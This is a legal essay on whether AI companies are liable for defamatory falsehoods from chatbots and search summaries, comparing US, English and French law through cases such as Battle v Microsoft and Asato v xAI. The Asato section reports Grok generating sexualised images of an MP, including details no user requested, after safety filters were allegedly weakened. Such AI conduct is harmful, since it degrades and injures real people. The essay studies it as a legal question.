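Microsoft's search engine, Bing, confused Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, with the similarly named Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Its summary, which Quinn Emanuel reproduces, introduced the educator as "The Aerospace Professor" and then attributed the other man's prison sentence to him: "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison".

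Battle sued in federal court in July 2023 without a lawyer, asking for $25 million. His claims included libel, negligence and product liability, so the case could have tested several theories of fault. Microsoft responded that he had agreed not to go to court.

In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland accepted Microsoft's argument that the dispute belonged in binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. Microsoft requires account holders to accept its Services Agreement, and asks them to click "Next" when it updates the terms. The agreement requires arbitration of disputes. It gives "dispute" a meaning "as broad as it can be", covering any claim "concerning the Services" under any legal theory, except some intellectual property claims. The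 services include Bing and Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

Battle objected that Microsoft had introduced new arbitration terms after he sued. He had clicked "Next" on the latest version in October 2023, three months into the case, but the version in force when he sued contained essentially the same clause. On 23 October 2024 the judge ordered arbitration and paused the lawsuit, without considering whether Microsoft had been at fault.

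The judge wrote that Battle's claims arose from his use of Microsoft's services, which is questionable because a libel claim depends on what Bing showed to other people. If Battle had never opened an account, the summary would have damaged him just as much and he could have stayed in court. Battle did not substantively answer Microsoft's arguments, and a lawyer might have persuaded the judge to read the clause more narrowly. In *Davitashvili v. Grubhub* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to send antitrust claims against the food delivery company to arbitration because they had no connection to its terms of use.

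An arbitration clause like Microsoft's could apply to many victims, since so many people have accounts with the large technology companies. It may even apply to someone who signs up only to find out what a chatbot writes about them. Microsoft lets users reject later changes to its arbitration section by post within 30 days, but doing so does not undo the agreement they have already made.

The fault requirement still applies in arbitration, so the arbitrator would have to decide under defamation law whether Microsoft had been careless. But the decision is usually private, courts can review it only on narrow grounds, and it does not guide later cases. Microsoft's clause also limits the arbitrator to relief for the individual, "not relief that would affect non-parties". It is unclear whether the arbitrator could order Microsoft to stop showing the merged biography to everybody else.

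For a claimant who mainly wants a decision, arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit. Microsoft's *Consumer Demand for Arbitration before the American Arbitration Association* (2026) lists a $225 filing fee. The outcome of Battle's arbitration is unknown. According to Haynes Boone, the docket did not show as of October 2025 whether it had finished. It is unclear whether Microsoft corrected Bing. Battle asked the court for an injunction in May 2024, ten months after suing, so he presumably did not consider the problem solved then.

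### A mayor and a senator

Brian Hood, mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, learned from members of the public that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal. ChatGPT also said he had gone to prison. Hood had worked for the subsidiary of Australia's central bank at the centre of the scandal, but he was the whistleblower (University of Technology Sydney, 2024). Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that he threatened to sue if OpenAI did not correct the false claims.

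He told The Courier, a local newspaper, that some paragraphs of ChatGPT's answer were entirely correct, with accurate names and dates, which made the invented prison term more disturbing. He sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the formal complaint that Australian law requires before a defamation suit, but had trouble working out whom to send it to. By February 2024 he had dropped the claim without filing suit.

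Hood would not have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault, because Australian defamation law, like England's, does not require this. Exactly what OpenAI changed after his notice is unclear. By late 2024 ChatGPT would not write his name or Jonathan Turley's.

Senator Marsha Blackburn got a much faster response. At a Senate hearing, she questioned a Google representative about what the company's Gemma model had invented about Starbuck, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She then found that Gemma had also invented an accusation against her, set during a 1987 campaign. She wrote to Google's chief executive on a Thursday, and that Friday night Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to the American radio station WTMA. Google said it had never intended Gemma for consumers.

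The removal limited who could easily reach Gemma but did not change what it would write. Developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Blackburn said Google told her that such errors are unavoidable in all language models and that the removal dealt with the risk well enough. In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) rejected both points and put Gemma's downloads at more than 200 million.

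### When companies act

Gemma had produced many of the statements in Starbuck's suit, but Google left it on AI Studio for at least eleven weeks after his lawyers complained. Google then removed it a day after a senator's letter. Meta told Starbuck the matter was closed when his lawyer complained privately, but apologised almost as soon as he sued and posted a video about it. In both cases the company already had evidence that the accusation was false, and the difference was who complained and how publicly.

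Their measures were also crude. Withdrawing a model from a website or blocking a name takes less work than finding out why the model produces the falsehood, but it leaves gaps, as it did with Meta's voice feature.

American rules of evidence give companies some reason to repair their systems promptly, because a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the company was careless beforehand. Starbuck could not have used Meta's August changes to prove fault in the answers that came before them. The rule would not have covered the December answers, for which the changes would have been good evidence that Meta knew about the accusation.

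These disputes are probably a poor guide to how often complaints succeed. People whose complaints a company fixes quietly have little reason to sue or call a reporter, so the public cases overrepresent failures. Gemma was also unusually easy to withdraw, because Google could take it off one website without inconveniencing most of its customers.

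## England and Wales: the defendant must prove truth

Every American claimant so far has had to look for fault inside the company, but a libel claimant in England and Wales does not have to. The claimant must show that the defendant published a statement that identifies him and has seriously harmed his reputation, or is likely to. He need not show that the statement was false or that anyone was careless. A defendant who wants to rely on the statement's truth must prove it. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own defamation statutes.

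No English court seems to have applied these rules to a falsehood that a chatbot made up. *AI liability in defamation Part II* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) reported no such judgment as of November 2025, and the solicitor Matthew Cleary knew of none when he wrote *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims* (2026). In August 2026 the Uzbek businessman Ovik Mkrtchyan won £105,000 over false claims on a "pink slime" website (Dinneen, 2026, *Russian propaganda website hit with record 'pink slime' payout*), but that award was against the website, not a chatbot company. The Belfast libel lawyer Paul Tweed is reportedly preparing a group action against OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon, which may test the rules.

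### Liability without fault

In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* ran a humorous piece about a motor festival in Dieppe, featuring Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham, with "a woman who is not his wife". The paper believed it had invented him. But a barrister called Thomas Artemus Jones, who had once written for the paper, sued, and friends testified that they thought the article was about him. The author and the editor swore that they had not had him in mind, and Jones's lawyers accepted this. The jury still awarded him £1,750. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910) the House of Lords, then the highest court, let the award stand. Lord Loreburn said that a defendant cannot escape by showing that he "intended in his own breast not to defame". The test is how readers who know the claimant would reasonably understand the words.

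The Court of Appeal went further in *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929). A married man at the races posed for a photographer with another woman and said that they were engaged, and the *Mirror* printed the picture with that news. His wife sued because acquaintances concluded that she had been living with him unmarried, and she won £500. The caption did not mention her, and the paper did not know she existed. Lord Justice Russell wrote that liability does not depend "on the intention of the defamer; but on the fact of defamation".

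*Newstead v London Express* (1940) is even closer to a search summary that confuses two people. The *Daily Express* accurately reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old Camberwell man, had gone to prison for bigamy. Another Harold Newstead, of about the same age, was a hairdresser there. The jury awarded the hairdresser only a farthing, but the Court of Appeal held that a true story about one man could libel the other. Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's summary confused with a convicted man of the same surname, could have relied on this case in England without finding out how the mistake happened.

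Under these precedents, much of the evidence that defeated Walters would not affect liability. In England, a publisher that invents an embezzlement accusation is liable even if it took every precaution known to the industry. Judge Cason refused to accept that result in Georgia. The usual justification is that the publisher chose to publish and profits from it, while the victim could do nothing to prevent the harm. That reasoning applies to an AI company at least as well as to a newspaper, because the company knows in advance that some of its answers will be false.

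There is one precedent for relaxing the rule. In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a Sunday newspaper printed an advertisement for an adult internet service with a photograph of a model who happened to look like the claimant. The High Court judge accepted that readers could have taken the model for her, but he refused to impose liability without fault, because no publisher can check whether a photograph resembles a stranger. He thought that doing so would breach Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

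An AI company would surely cite *O'Shea* and say that it cannot check its answers either, but it would first have to show that Article 10 covers those answers. Huq (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?*, argues that developers should be able to rely on Article 10 even though no human chose the words. Huq draws on *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted that holding a news portal liable for its readers' comments interfered with its freedom of expression, but found the interference justified, so the portal lost. The comparison with *O'Shea* is also weak because the newspaper could not have known that the woman existed, whereas a chatbot usually defames somebody whose name the user has just typed.

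### Serious harm

Parliament introduced the serious harm test in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 to discourage weak claims. In the leading case, *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), a French engineer sued over several newspapers' reports of his former wife's allegations against him. The Supreme Court held that a court must look at the words' actual effect on the people who read them, not only at whether words of that kind tend to do serious harm.

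*How Online Defamation Cases Are Decided*, a chapter on libel and the internet, explains how claimants can meet this test. The best evidence is testimony from a reader who thought less of the claimant. Without such testimony, a claimant can ask the court to infer serious harm from the gravity of the accusation, the number of readers, whether any of them knew the claimant, and whether others who know the claimant are likely to come across the accusation. Lachaux won on an inference of this kind.

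That inference is harder to draw for a chatbot. A newspaper's circulation is public, but only the company can see how many users received a particular accusation, and the wording changes from one answer to the next. An English claimant may therefore need the company's records to prove how many people read the falsehood.

According to Inforrm, a media law blog, Walters would probably have failed the serious harm test because the statement reached only one reader, who did not believe it. The small audience alone would not have defeated his claim. The chapter on online cases notes that the High Court said in *Amersi v Leslie* that publication to relatively few people can still cause very serious harm. The test should be met if one board member believes that the charity's bookkeeper embezzled money and ends her contract.

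Claimants also cannot rely much on answers their own side collected. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), the claimant could identify only five readers in England, three of whom were connected with him. The Court of Appeal stopped the case as an abuse of process, because so little was at stake. Five of the six recipients in Starbuck's suit against Meta were colleagues or family.

Harm to a body that trades for profit counts as serious only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Wolf River's cancelled contracts are the sort of evidence an English court would want. A firm that discovers a false summary before any customer reacts to it would have to show that serious losses were likely.

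Warnings about mistakes could matter here, since they may make readers less likely to believe an accusation, and they could also affect its meaning. In *Charleston v News Group* (1995), a tabloid printed pornographic photographs with the faces of two soap-opera actors added, alongside text explaining that a computer game had done this without their consent. The House of Lords held that the pictures did not libel the actors, because an ordinary reader reads the whole article. But that text dealt with those particular pictures, while a chatbot's standing notice is a general warning that it makes mistakes.

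### Truth, opinion and public interest

Section 2 of the Act provides a defence if the defendant shows that the statement is substantially true. This is easy when the claimant has a conviction, because the Civil Evidence Act 1968 makes it conclusive proof in a libel case that he committed the offence. If the chatbot invented the conviction, the company could still try to prove that the claimant committed the crime, but it would fail if he were innocent. Minor errors do not defeat the defence, so a company could win if its chatbot gave the wrong year for a real fraud conviction.

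The burden of proof matters more when the accusation is vague. Suppose a chatbot writes that a retired teacher used to hit pupils in the 1980s. No court record could refute this, and the school may have closed. An American teacher who sued would have to prove that it never happened, which could be nearly impossible. In England, a company relying on the truth defence would have to prove the accusation, and would fail if it could not find a pupil who remembered being hit.

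English courts treat someone who repeats an allegation as if he had made it himself, so a company cannot prove truth by showing that a source made the accusation. An AI Overview that accurately repeats a newspaper's libel could therefore be as unlawful as one that invents it, if Google counts as its publisher.

Section 3 protects honest opinion. The statement must be recognisable as opinion, indicate its basis, and be one that an honest person could have held on the basis of facts that existed at the time. The defence does not cover a claim that someone went to prison, because that is a statement of fact. It also fails if a chatbot calls a builder dishonest on the basis of court cases it made up, since those cases never existed.

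It is less clear whether the honest opinion defence covers a chatbot's opinions when they are based on real facts. Suppose a chatbot accurately summarises a report on a collapsed bridge and adds that the engineer was incompetent. An honest person could hold that opinion. But the defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold it, and presumably nobody at the company had any opinion about the engineer. A court might accept that a company can hold an opinion through a system it has built, though that would be a considerable stretch. If the court did not accept this, the company could be liable for a sentence that a newspaper columnist who believed it could lawfully write.

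English law usually takes account of a publisher's care through the section 4 defence, which covers statements on matters of public interest. The defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Judges consider what the journalist checked, whom she asked and how urgent the story was. A newspaper that investigated properly can win even if its story turns out to be false.

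Nobody at an AI company knew the sentence existed, so nobody there could have believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The company's staff may well have believed that it was in the public interest to offer a service that answers questions about public affairs, but section 4 refers to the statement the claimant is suing over, not to the service that produced it. Simkins' *"Free software" activist wins libel claim over alleged responsibility for harassment campaign* describes a case in which the defendants relied on truth, honest opinion and public interest but called no witnesses, and lost. An AI company could call witnesses, but none could testify to a belief about the sentence.

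Having no people involved in producing a chatbot's statements helps an AI company in the United States, but in England it deprives the company of a defence that a careful newspaper would have. The company could regain the defence only if its staff considered a complaint and decided, for good reasons, that the accusation should stay.

The UK Human Rights Blog also expects these defences to fail, because a non-human AI cannot prove a subjective belief. That reasoning fits the public interest defence if the belief in question is that of the company's staff rather than the AI's. It does not fit the truth defence, which protects a true statement even if everyone involved thought it was false.

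### Who counts as the publisher

A claimant still has to show that the company published the statement, and on this question English law considers what the defendant knew. Traditionally, everyone who knowingly takes part in publishing a libel, or who causes or authorises its publication, is liable for all of the damage, as Nelsons' *The Court Look At Who Is Responsible For The Publication* explains. Over the past twenty years, judges have had to decide how this rule applies to companies that automatically carry other people's words.

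In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), John Bunt sued three internet providers because their customers had used their connections to post libels about him. Mr Justice Eady held that the providers were not publishers, because a publisher must have "knowing involvement" in the publication of the words and a passive part is not enough. He compared the providers with a telephone company. But he also wrote that someone who assumes general responsibility for a publication, as an editor does, could be a publisher without being aware of the words.

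The same judge, Eady, decided *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). A Google search for one of the claimant's training courses showed a snippet, an automatic extract from an internet forum, that called the course a scam. Eady held that Google was only a "facilitator" and had not published the snippet, because a computer had found and displayed the text and no employee had taken part. He also thought that a complaint did not automatically make Google a publisher. Google could block particular pages, but it did not control the forum, and the same words could appear at other addresses.

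*Tamiz v Google* (2013) concerned comments on a blog hosted by Google's Blogger service. This time the Court of Appeal thought that Google might become a publisher if it left the comments up after a complaint. It compared Google with a golf club that leaves a libellous notice on its wall. Google had designed the service and could remove anything on it, which was not true of search results. The claim still failed because the comments had disappeared soon after the complaint and, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Can Google be sued for the content of blogs on its platform?* (2013) reports, the court considered the probable damage trivial.

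The most thorough attempt to extend these rules to AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement from July 2026. Its drafters are all lawyers, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice, chairs the taskforce (5RB, *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but judges will probably take it seriously.

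The taskforce changed its approach to libel between the draft and the final statement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's draft distinguished people who create a libel from people who pass it on, and suggested that the maker of an autonomous AI might belong to the second group. Under the final statement, the question is whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to have done so if it reviews the output before publication, or deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

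AI Overviews fit the second description well, since Google puts them at the top of a public page. A chatbot's answer to one user is less obviously published to the public, although millions of people can ask the same question. A company would be unwise to try to avoid publisher status by not checking anything, because a court could still find that it had used AI to publish.

The taskforce is more cautious about a developer that has only licensed its model to others. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, such a developer might still be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. This test resembles the reasoning in *Tamiz* and would presumably matter most once the developer had received a complaint.

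### Protection for those who are not authors

A defendant who published a libel may still avoid liability under section 1 of the *Defamation Act 1996*. He must show that he was not the statement's author, editor or publisher, that he took reasonable care, and that he neither knew nor had reason to believe that he was contributing to a defamatory publication. "Publisher" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of libel law, covering only businesses that issue material to the public. The section was meant for printers, booksellers and internet providers.

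For a company that qualifies, this is a negligence rule under which the company must prove that it was careful. The Act also requires courts to consider the author's previous conduct. A bookseller has a weaker defence if the writer is notorious for libels, and a firm that runs somebody else's chatbot would have to explain why it trusted a system that it knew made things up. After a specific complaint, the firm could hardly deny that it had reason to believe there was a problem.

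Section 5 of the 2013 Act gives a defence to a website operator that did not post the statement itself. A claimant who cannot identify the poster can send the operator a notice, and the operator keeps its defence by following a timetable for contacting the poster and removing the statement. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that it is unclear who the "poster" of an AI-generated statement would be. The user only asked a question, and no other person contributed to the answer. Tweed plans to argue that chatbot answers are new material that falls outside the section.

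Section 10 prevents courts from hearing a claim against anyone who is not the author, editor or publisher, unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of them. If an AI company persuaded a court that it was not the author of its chatbot's answers, there would usually be no author to sue instead, so the claim could still go ahead. Section 10 would protect the company only where a user had written the libel into the prompt.

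### Search engine or author?

Much therefore depends on whether a chatbot's operator is more like Google in 2009 or more like an author. If it is an author, how careful it was does not matter. If it passes on somebody else's words, it may not be liable before someone complains, and perhaps not afterwards.

The argument for treating a chatbot as a search engine is that the facts Eady relied on are still present. A computer produces the answer automatically, the user decides what to ask, and no employee takes part or could read the answers in advance. If Google was not a publisher in 2009 because no human was involved, the same reasoning should apply now.

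But the snippet was an extract from a forum post that a person had written, so Google was facilitating the publication of someone else's words. When ChatGPT accused Walters of embezzlement, the accusation existed nowhere else. A user who asks a chatbot to write an article calling his neighbour a thief is the source of the libel, but Riehl only asked for a summary of a lawsuit. Eady's reason for leniency after a complaint is also weaker here, because an AI company controls the system that produces the words. Its control is incomplete, as Meta's failed fixes showed, but Google had no control over the forum.

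The argument that the company is the author starts from the 1996 Act, which defines an author as the "originator" of a statement. On this argument, the company is the originator because it trained the model, wrote its instructions and offers the answers under its own brand. Digitalis, a reputation-management firm, thinks the company behind ChatGPT is arguably both author and publisher. English law has long held businesses liable for libels in routine paperwork. In *Davidson v Barclays Bank* (1940), a bank mistakenly returned a bookmaker's cheque with a note that there was not enough money in his account, and had to pay damages for libel. The bank would very likely still have been liable if a computer had printed the note.

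That comparison is imperfect because the bank chose the wording in advance and only applied it to the wrong customer, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose any of the words about Walters. Parliament in 1996 was presumably thinking of an originator who had composed something. OpenAI's best reply to the authorship argument is that it built a tool, and that the maker of a word processor is not the author of its users' letters. This reply is good for a developer whose model runs inside other firms' products, but much less convincing for a company that runs its own chatbot, because a word processor does not add accusations of crime that the user never typed.

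*Bunt v Tilley* suggests how a company could be liable even though no human wrote the words. Eady quoted an older judgment to the effect that a publisher who intends to publish cannot plead ignorance of the contents. OpenAI did not intend to publish the accusation against Walters, but it did intend its chatbot to give answers and its users to read them, which looks like an assumption of general responsibility. An English court will therefore probably hold a company liable, without fault, for false statements that its own chatbot composes. A summary that sticks closely to a single page is harder to classify because it is more like a search snippet.

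Disclaimers should matter less in libel claims than in claims for negligent misstatement. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a provider is less likely to be responsible for a negligent misstatement if it clearly labels the text as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. In those cases the person suing is the reader, who saw the label and could decide how much to rely on the answer. A libel claimant is suing over what other people read, so the label gave them no such choice.

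### The offer of amends

Parliament has long recognised that cases like *Hulton* can be harsh on innocent publishers. Under sections 2 to 4 of the 1996 Act, a defendant can make an offer of amends before serving its defence, in which it offers to correct the statement, apologise, and pay compensation and costs. If the claimant accepts, the libel case ends, and a judge sets the compensation if the parties cannot agree. Judges commonly reduce it by about a third or a half to reward prompt settlement.

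If the claimant refuses the offer, it becomes a complete defence unless the claimant proves that the defendant knew or had reason to believe that the statement referred to the claimant and was false and defamatory. In *Milne v Express Newspapers* (2004), the Court of Appeal read "reason to believe" as requiring something close to recklessness, so carelessness is not enough. The claimant therefore has to prove an English version of the American "actual malice" standard, but only after the defendant has offered to apologise and pay.

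This defence could suit an AI company well. Before any complaint, nobody there would know about the accusation, so a claimant who rejected a proper offer would almost certainly lose. The company would have to give up its other defences to rely on the offer, but those would be of little use if the chatbot had invented a crime. If the company had ignored a complaint, the defence would be weaker, because the claimant could prove that someone there had been told. Publishing the correction would also be awkward. The Act requires publication in a reasonable and practicable manner, which for a private answer might mean finding the users who received it and writing to them.

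### Time and place

A claimant normally has one year to sue. Before 2013, each new sale or download started a fresh year. This rule came from *Duke of Brunswick v Harmer* (1849), in which the Duke sued over a seventeen-year-old newspaper that he had sent his servant to buy. Under section 8 of the 2013 Act, the year runs from the first publication if the same publisher repeats substantially the same statement. Cleary asks whether a chatbot's answers to new prompts, perhaps years apart, are repeats or new publications. A reworded accusation of the same crime may well be substantially the same. But section 8 applies only if the first publication was to the public or a section of it, and a private answer to one user arguably is not. In that case, each private answer would start its own year.

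Most of the likely defendants are American, and section 9 allows a court to hear a claim against a defendant based abroad only if it is satisfied that England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. Someone who lives and works in Leeds, and whose employer read the chatbot's answer there, should meet this test, but Starbuck, who lives in Tennessee, almost certainly would not.

Collecting the money may be harder. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 statute, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost in an American court too. An English judgment based on liability without fault fails the first test. The claimant would have to show that the company was at fault by American standards, or collect from its assets in Britain.

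### Asato v xAI

The English case closest to these questions is about sexualised images made by a chatbot, and is not a libel claim. In January 2026 Jess Asato, a Labour MP, criticised the use of xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women without their consent. Users of X then prompted Grok to make such images of her. In June she sued xAI, which has since been renamed SpaceXSI, in the High Court.

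Asato relies on data protection law and the tort of misuse of private information. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), she alleges that Grok's instructions placed "no restrictions" on adult sexual content and told it to assume good intent, and that xAI had weakened its earlier safety filters. One video, made from a television interview she had given, contained details that no user had requested. She wants damages and an order requiring xAI to delete the images and take technical measures to stop Grok making more.

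Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's defence, dated 29 October. The company had removed images that broke its rules, including that video. It argues that the remaining images cannot infringe her privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious. It also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content" of the prompts. Asato answered that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from its own account, yet presents itself as a bystander. The court had not ruled by late November.

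Asato had good reasons not to choose libel. A libel has to convey something false about its subject, and *Charleston* suggests that a picture viewers know to be fake does not. The company's argument about obvious fictions might therefore defeat a libel claim, but it is open to dispute in a privacy case. Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert, said in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* (2026) that an image made to look exactly like someone in order to degrade her misuses her private information. Asato's injury is also mainly humiliation, which the serious harm test does not measure, and the time limit for her claims is generally six years, compared with one year for libel.

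People whom a chatbot has accused of a crime could also turn to data protection law. Its accuracy principle, on which Arve Hjalmar Holmen relied in Norway, has no serious harm threshold. In *Aven v Orbis* (2020), two Russian businessmen each won £18,000 over an inaccurate allegation in a private intelligence report, without suing for libel. But the judge considered whether the firm had taken reasonable steps to check the allegation, so carelessness becomes relevant again in a data protection claim. Companies cannot bring such a claim, because data protection law covers only living individuals.

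It also replaces the question of who published the words with the question of who is the "controller", the one who decides why and how to process the data. SpaceXSI's argument about prompts shows that this question can be just as contentious. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) suggests that a ruling for Asato on developers' responsibility could later extend to other torts. A libel claimant would certainly cite a finding that a company must answer for details its system added to a user's request. The company would reply that a controller is not necessarily a publisher, and that publication still requires knowing involvement in the words under *Bunt v Tilley*.

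## France: presumed intent and the defence of good faith

An English libel claimant does not have to prove intent. In France intent is part of the offence, but courts presume it from the defamatory words and leave the defendant to show good faith. When a chatbot wrote the words, an American public figure loses if no one at the company had the required state of mind, whereas in France the company loses if no one there can show good faith.

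Several rules limit the advantage that presumed intent gives the claimant. French press law sets very short deadlines for suing, makes individuals rather than companies criminally liable, and mostly rules out ordinary negligence claims. In 2013 the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for civil and criminal cases, also held that Google's automatic search suggestions did not reflect any intention by Google to speak. How French law treats chatbots depends largely on whether that reasoning also covers the full sentences they produce.

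### Defamation, insult and the need for a public

The law of 29 July 1881 on freedom of the press applies to speech in general, including online. A French Sénat report describes it as a founding text that deserves protection but is less and less suited to the internet. Article 29 defines defamation as alleging or attributing a fact that harms a person's honour or standing. A statement can be defamatory even if it is worded as doubtful or repeats someone else's accusation. A chatbot's answer that a man was "reportedly" convicted of theft can therefore be defamatory.

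Defaming a private person carries a fine of up to €12,000. The victim can start a criminal case or sue for damages in a civil court, which applies the same 1881 law. According to a summary of a 1989 ruling by Dalloz, a legal publisher, judges do not consider how sensitive the victim is or what the public already thinks of him.

Abuse that contains no factual claim is an insult, which is a separate offence. Francillon (2011), in *Délits de presse*, warns that this distinction is harder to draw than it looks. He was discussing a 2010 ruling about a rapper who had written that the police had killed hundreds of "our brothers" and gone unpunished. The Cour de cassation held that this was not defamation, because an accusation must be precise enough to be proved and contested. Calling someone a "crook" is usually an insult, while saying they were "convicted of fraud in 2019" is defamation. Chatbots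 tend to invent dates, courts and sentences, so most of their accusations would fall under defamation.

Claimants have to choose the right offence at the outset, because under article 53 the case is void unless the summons identifies the words and states which offence they amount to. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld these formalities for civil suits too in *Décision n° 2013* (2013). Since a chatbot words its answers differently each time, a French victim would be wise to have a bailiff record what appeared on the screen, as both companies in the Google cases below did.

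The words must also reach the public. Otherwise defamation is only a petty offence with a fine of up to €38, although the victim can still claim damages. In *Eric S., Google c./ Lyonnaise de garantie* (2011), the Cour d'appel de Paris held that Google's suggestions were public because anyone using the search engine could see them and the users shared no common interest. An AI Overview would easily pass that test.

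A chatbot's answer to one user is a harder case. A 2004 statute on the digital economy defines online communication to the public as transmission "on individual request" of data that is not private correspondence, so an answer is not private merely because a user asked for it. But only that user can see the conversation, so it somewhat resembles private correspondence. A claimant would reply that the company offers the same service to everybody and that correspondence has a human sender. If that argument fails, the chatbot's answer is a less serious matter in French law than a search summary with the same words.

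### Ten days to prove truth, three months to sue

Under French law, a statement can be defamatory even if it is true. Truth is a defence, but article 35 requires the defendant to prove it. The proof must be complete and match the full scope of the accusation, so evidence that a man was questioned about a theft does not prove that he stole. Article 55 gives the defendant ten days from the summons to serve the facts, documents and witnesses it relies on. A company whose chatbot invented a crime would have no such evidence. If the chatbot had merged two people with the same name, the company would have genuine court records, but about the wrong man.

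Truth is not always a defence to defamation in France. Until 2011, defendants could not prove facts more than ten years old, but the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2011* (2011) struck down that rule. They still cannot prove facts about a person's private life, except for sexual offences against children. An operator whose chatbot accurately reveals an affair could therefore face a defamation claim and be unable to use truth as a defence. According to the Dalloz summary, only the presumption of bad faith remains in such cases, so the defendant has to rely on the defence of good faith.

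Claimants face an equally strict deadline of three months from publication under article 65, and in a civil suit they must then take a procedural step at least every three months to keep the claim from expiring. For online text, the period starts on the day it is first posted, whether or not the victim has seen it, according to *Prescription des infractions de presse sur Internet*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

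A letter of complaint does not stop the limitation period from running. Kriss Laure, a company that sells diet products, wrote to Google France on 11 March 2011 about a search suggestion that called it a sect. The company had a bailiff record the suggestion on 25 March and sued on 4 May. Robby Starbuck complained to Google for almost two years before he sued in Delaware. In France, he would have lost the right to sue over most of the earlier answers during that time.

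Chatbots make it unclear when the three-month limitation period starts. French courts normally treat the reproduction of an already published text as a new publication with its own deadline. In a 2017 ruling discussed by CMS, the Cour de cassation's criminal chamber held that a website owner who deliberately reactivated an old site had published its contents again. A month earlier, it had found no new publication in a case about Google's search suggestions. The word "scam" appeared next to an estate agency's name in December 2009, had gone by late February 2010 and was back on 25 March. The agency filed its complaint on 8 June, within three months of the reappearance but not of the first appearance. The court held that the claim was too late because an automatic process had brought the word back and Google had shown no will to publish it again.

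An AI company would cite this ruling to argue that the three months began when the first user received the accusation. That would be harsh on victims, who usually cannot find out when that was. But the ruling leaves room for a different answer, because the court referred to the juxtaposition of words by a function built into a search engine and said that Google's will was absent "in this case". A chatbot composes a new text for each user, which is hard to describe as the same publication staying online.

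### Intent inferred from the words

Under the French criminal code, an offence of this class requires intent. For defamation, the writer must be aware that the words damage someone's honour but need not wish to hurt anyone. Courts presume that awareness from the words themselves, but the defendant can rebut the presumption.

The presumption works well for human writers, because anyone who writes that his neighbour went to prison for theft almost certainly knows what the sentence means and what effect it will have. It lacks that basis when a chatbot writes the sentence, because nobody at the company has read it. Google made this argument when Kriss Laure sued, saying that a machine cannot act in bad faith and that presuming bad faith denied the company a fair trial.

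In *Kriss Laure / Larry P., Google Inc* (2012), the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris looked at what people had done. Those in charge of the search engine knew about the suggestion from 11 March 2011, when Kriss Laure's letter arrived, and refused to remove it. Yahoo had shown the same suggestion and deleted it on request. This reasoning makes the presumption of intent unnecessary after a complaint, because the defendants actually knew. It does not help someone a chatbot defames before anyone has complained.

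The outcome for that person depends on how a court understands the presumption of intent. If it is a shortcut for proving intent that probably existed, it should give way when everyone agrees there was none. If it is a rule that puts the burden of showing good faith on the defendant, the company loses unless it meets that burden. French judges have had little reason to choose between these readings, because until recently every defamatory sentence had a human author. A criminal court would probably find it harder to convict an executive on a presumption everyone knows to be untrue than a civil court would to hold the company liable on it.

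The timing of the defence also favours claimants. In the United States, OpenAI could defeat Walters on fault without a trial. In France, *Amendement no CL754* (Moutchou, 2018), a proposal that a committee of the National Assembly adopted, specified that an investigating judge may not examine evidence of truth or good faith, because these questions belong to the trial court. So a defendant in a criminal case cannot use good faith to avoid a trial.

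### What good faith could mean for a model

Defendants traditionally show good faith by meeting four conditions: a legitimate aim, no personal animosity, prudent wording and serious inquiry. They normally have to meet all four, and courts look at the evidence they had on the day of publication. Evidence that turns up later may prove that the statement was true, but not that it was made in good faith.

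A journalist's legitimate aim is to inform the public. A model has no aims, so a court would have to look at the company's. Offering a service that answers questions is legitimate, but courts usually require a legitimate aim for the particular accusation, and nobody had any purpose in accusing this person. Courts might still accept the company's general purpose, since answering a user's question at least connects the service to the accusation.

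Absence of personal animosity is the easiest condition for an AI company to meet, unless the claimant can prove deliberate bias of the kind Starbuck alleges.

Judges can assess from the text whether the wording was prudent. A flat statement that someone "was sentenced to eighteen years in prison" is imprudent if the system had no support for it. Phrases such as "according to one report" would help if the report existed. A permanent warning under every answer is less useful, because French courts look for prudence in how the writer presents a particular accusation.

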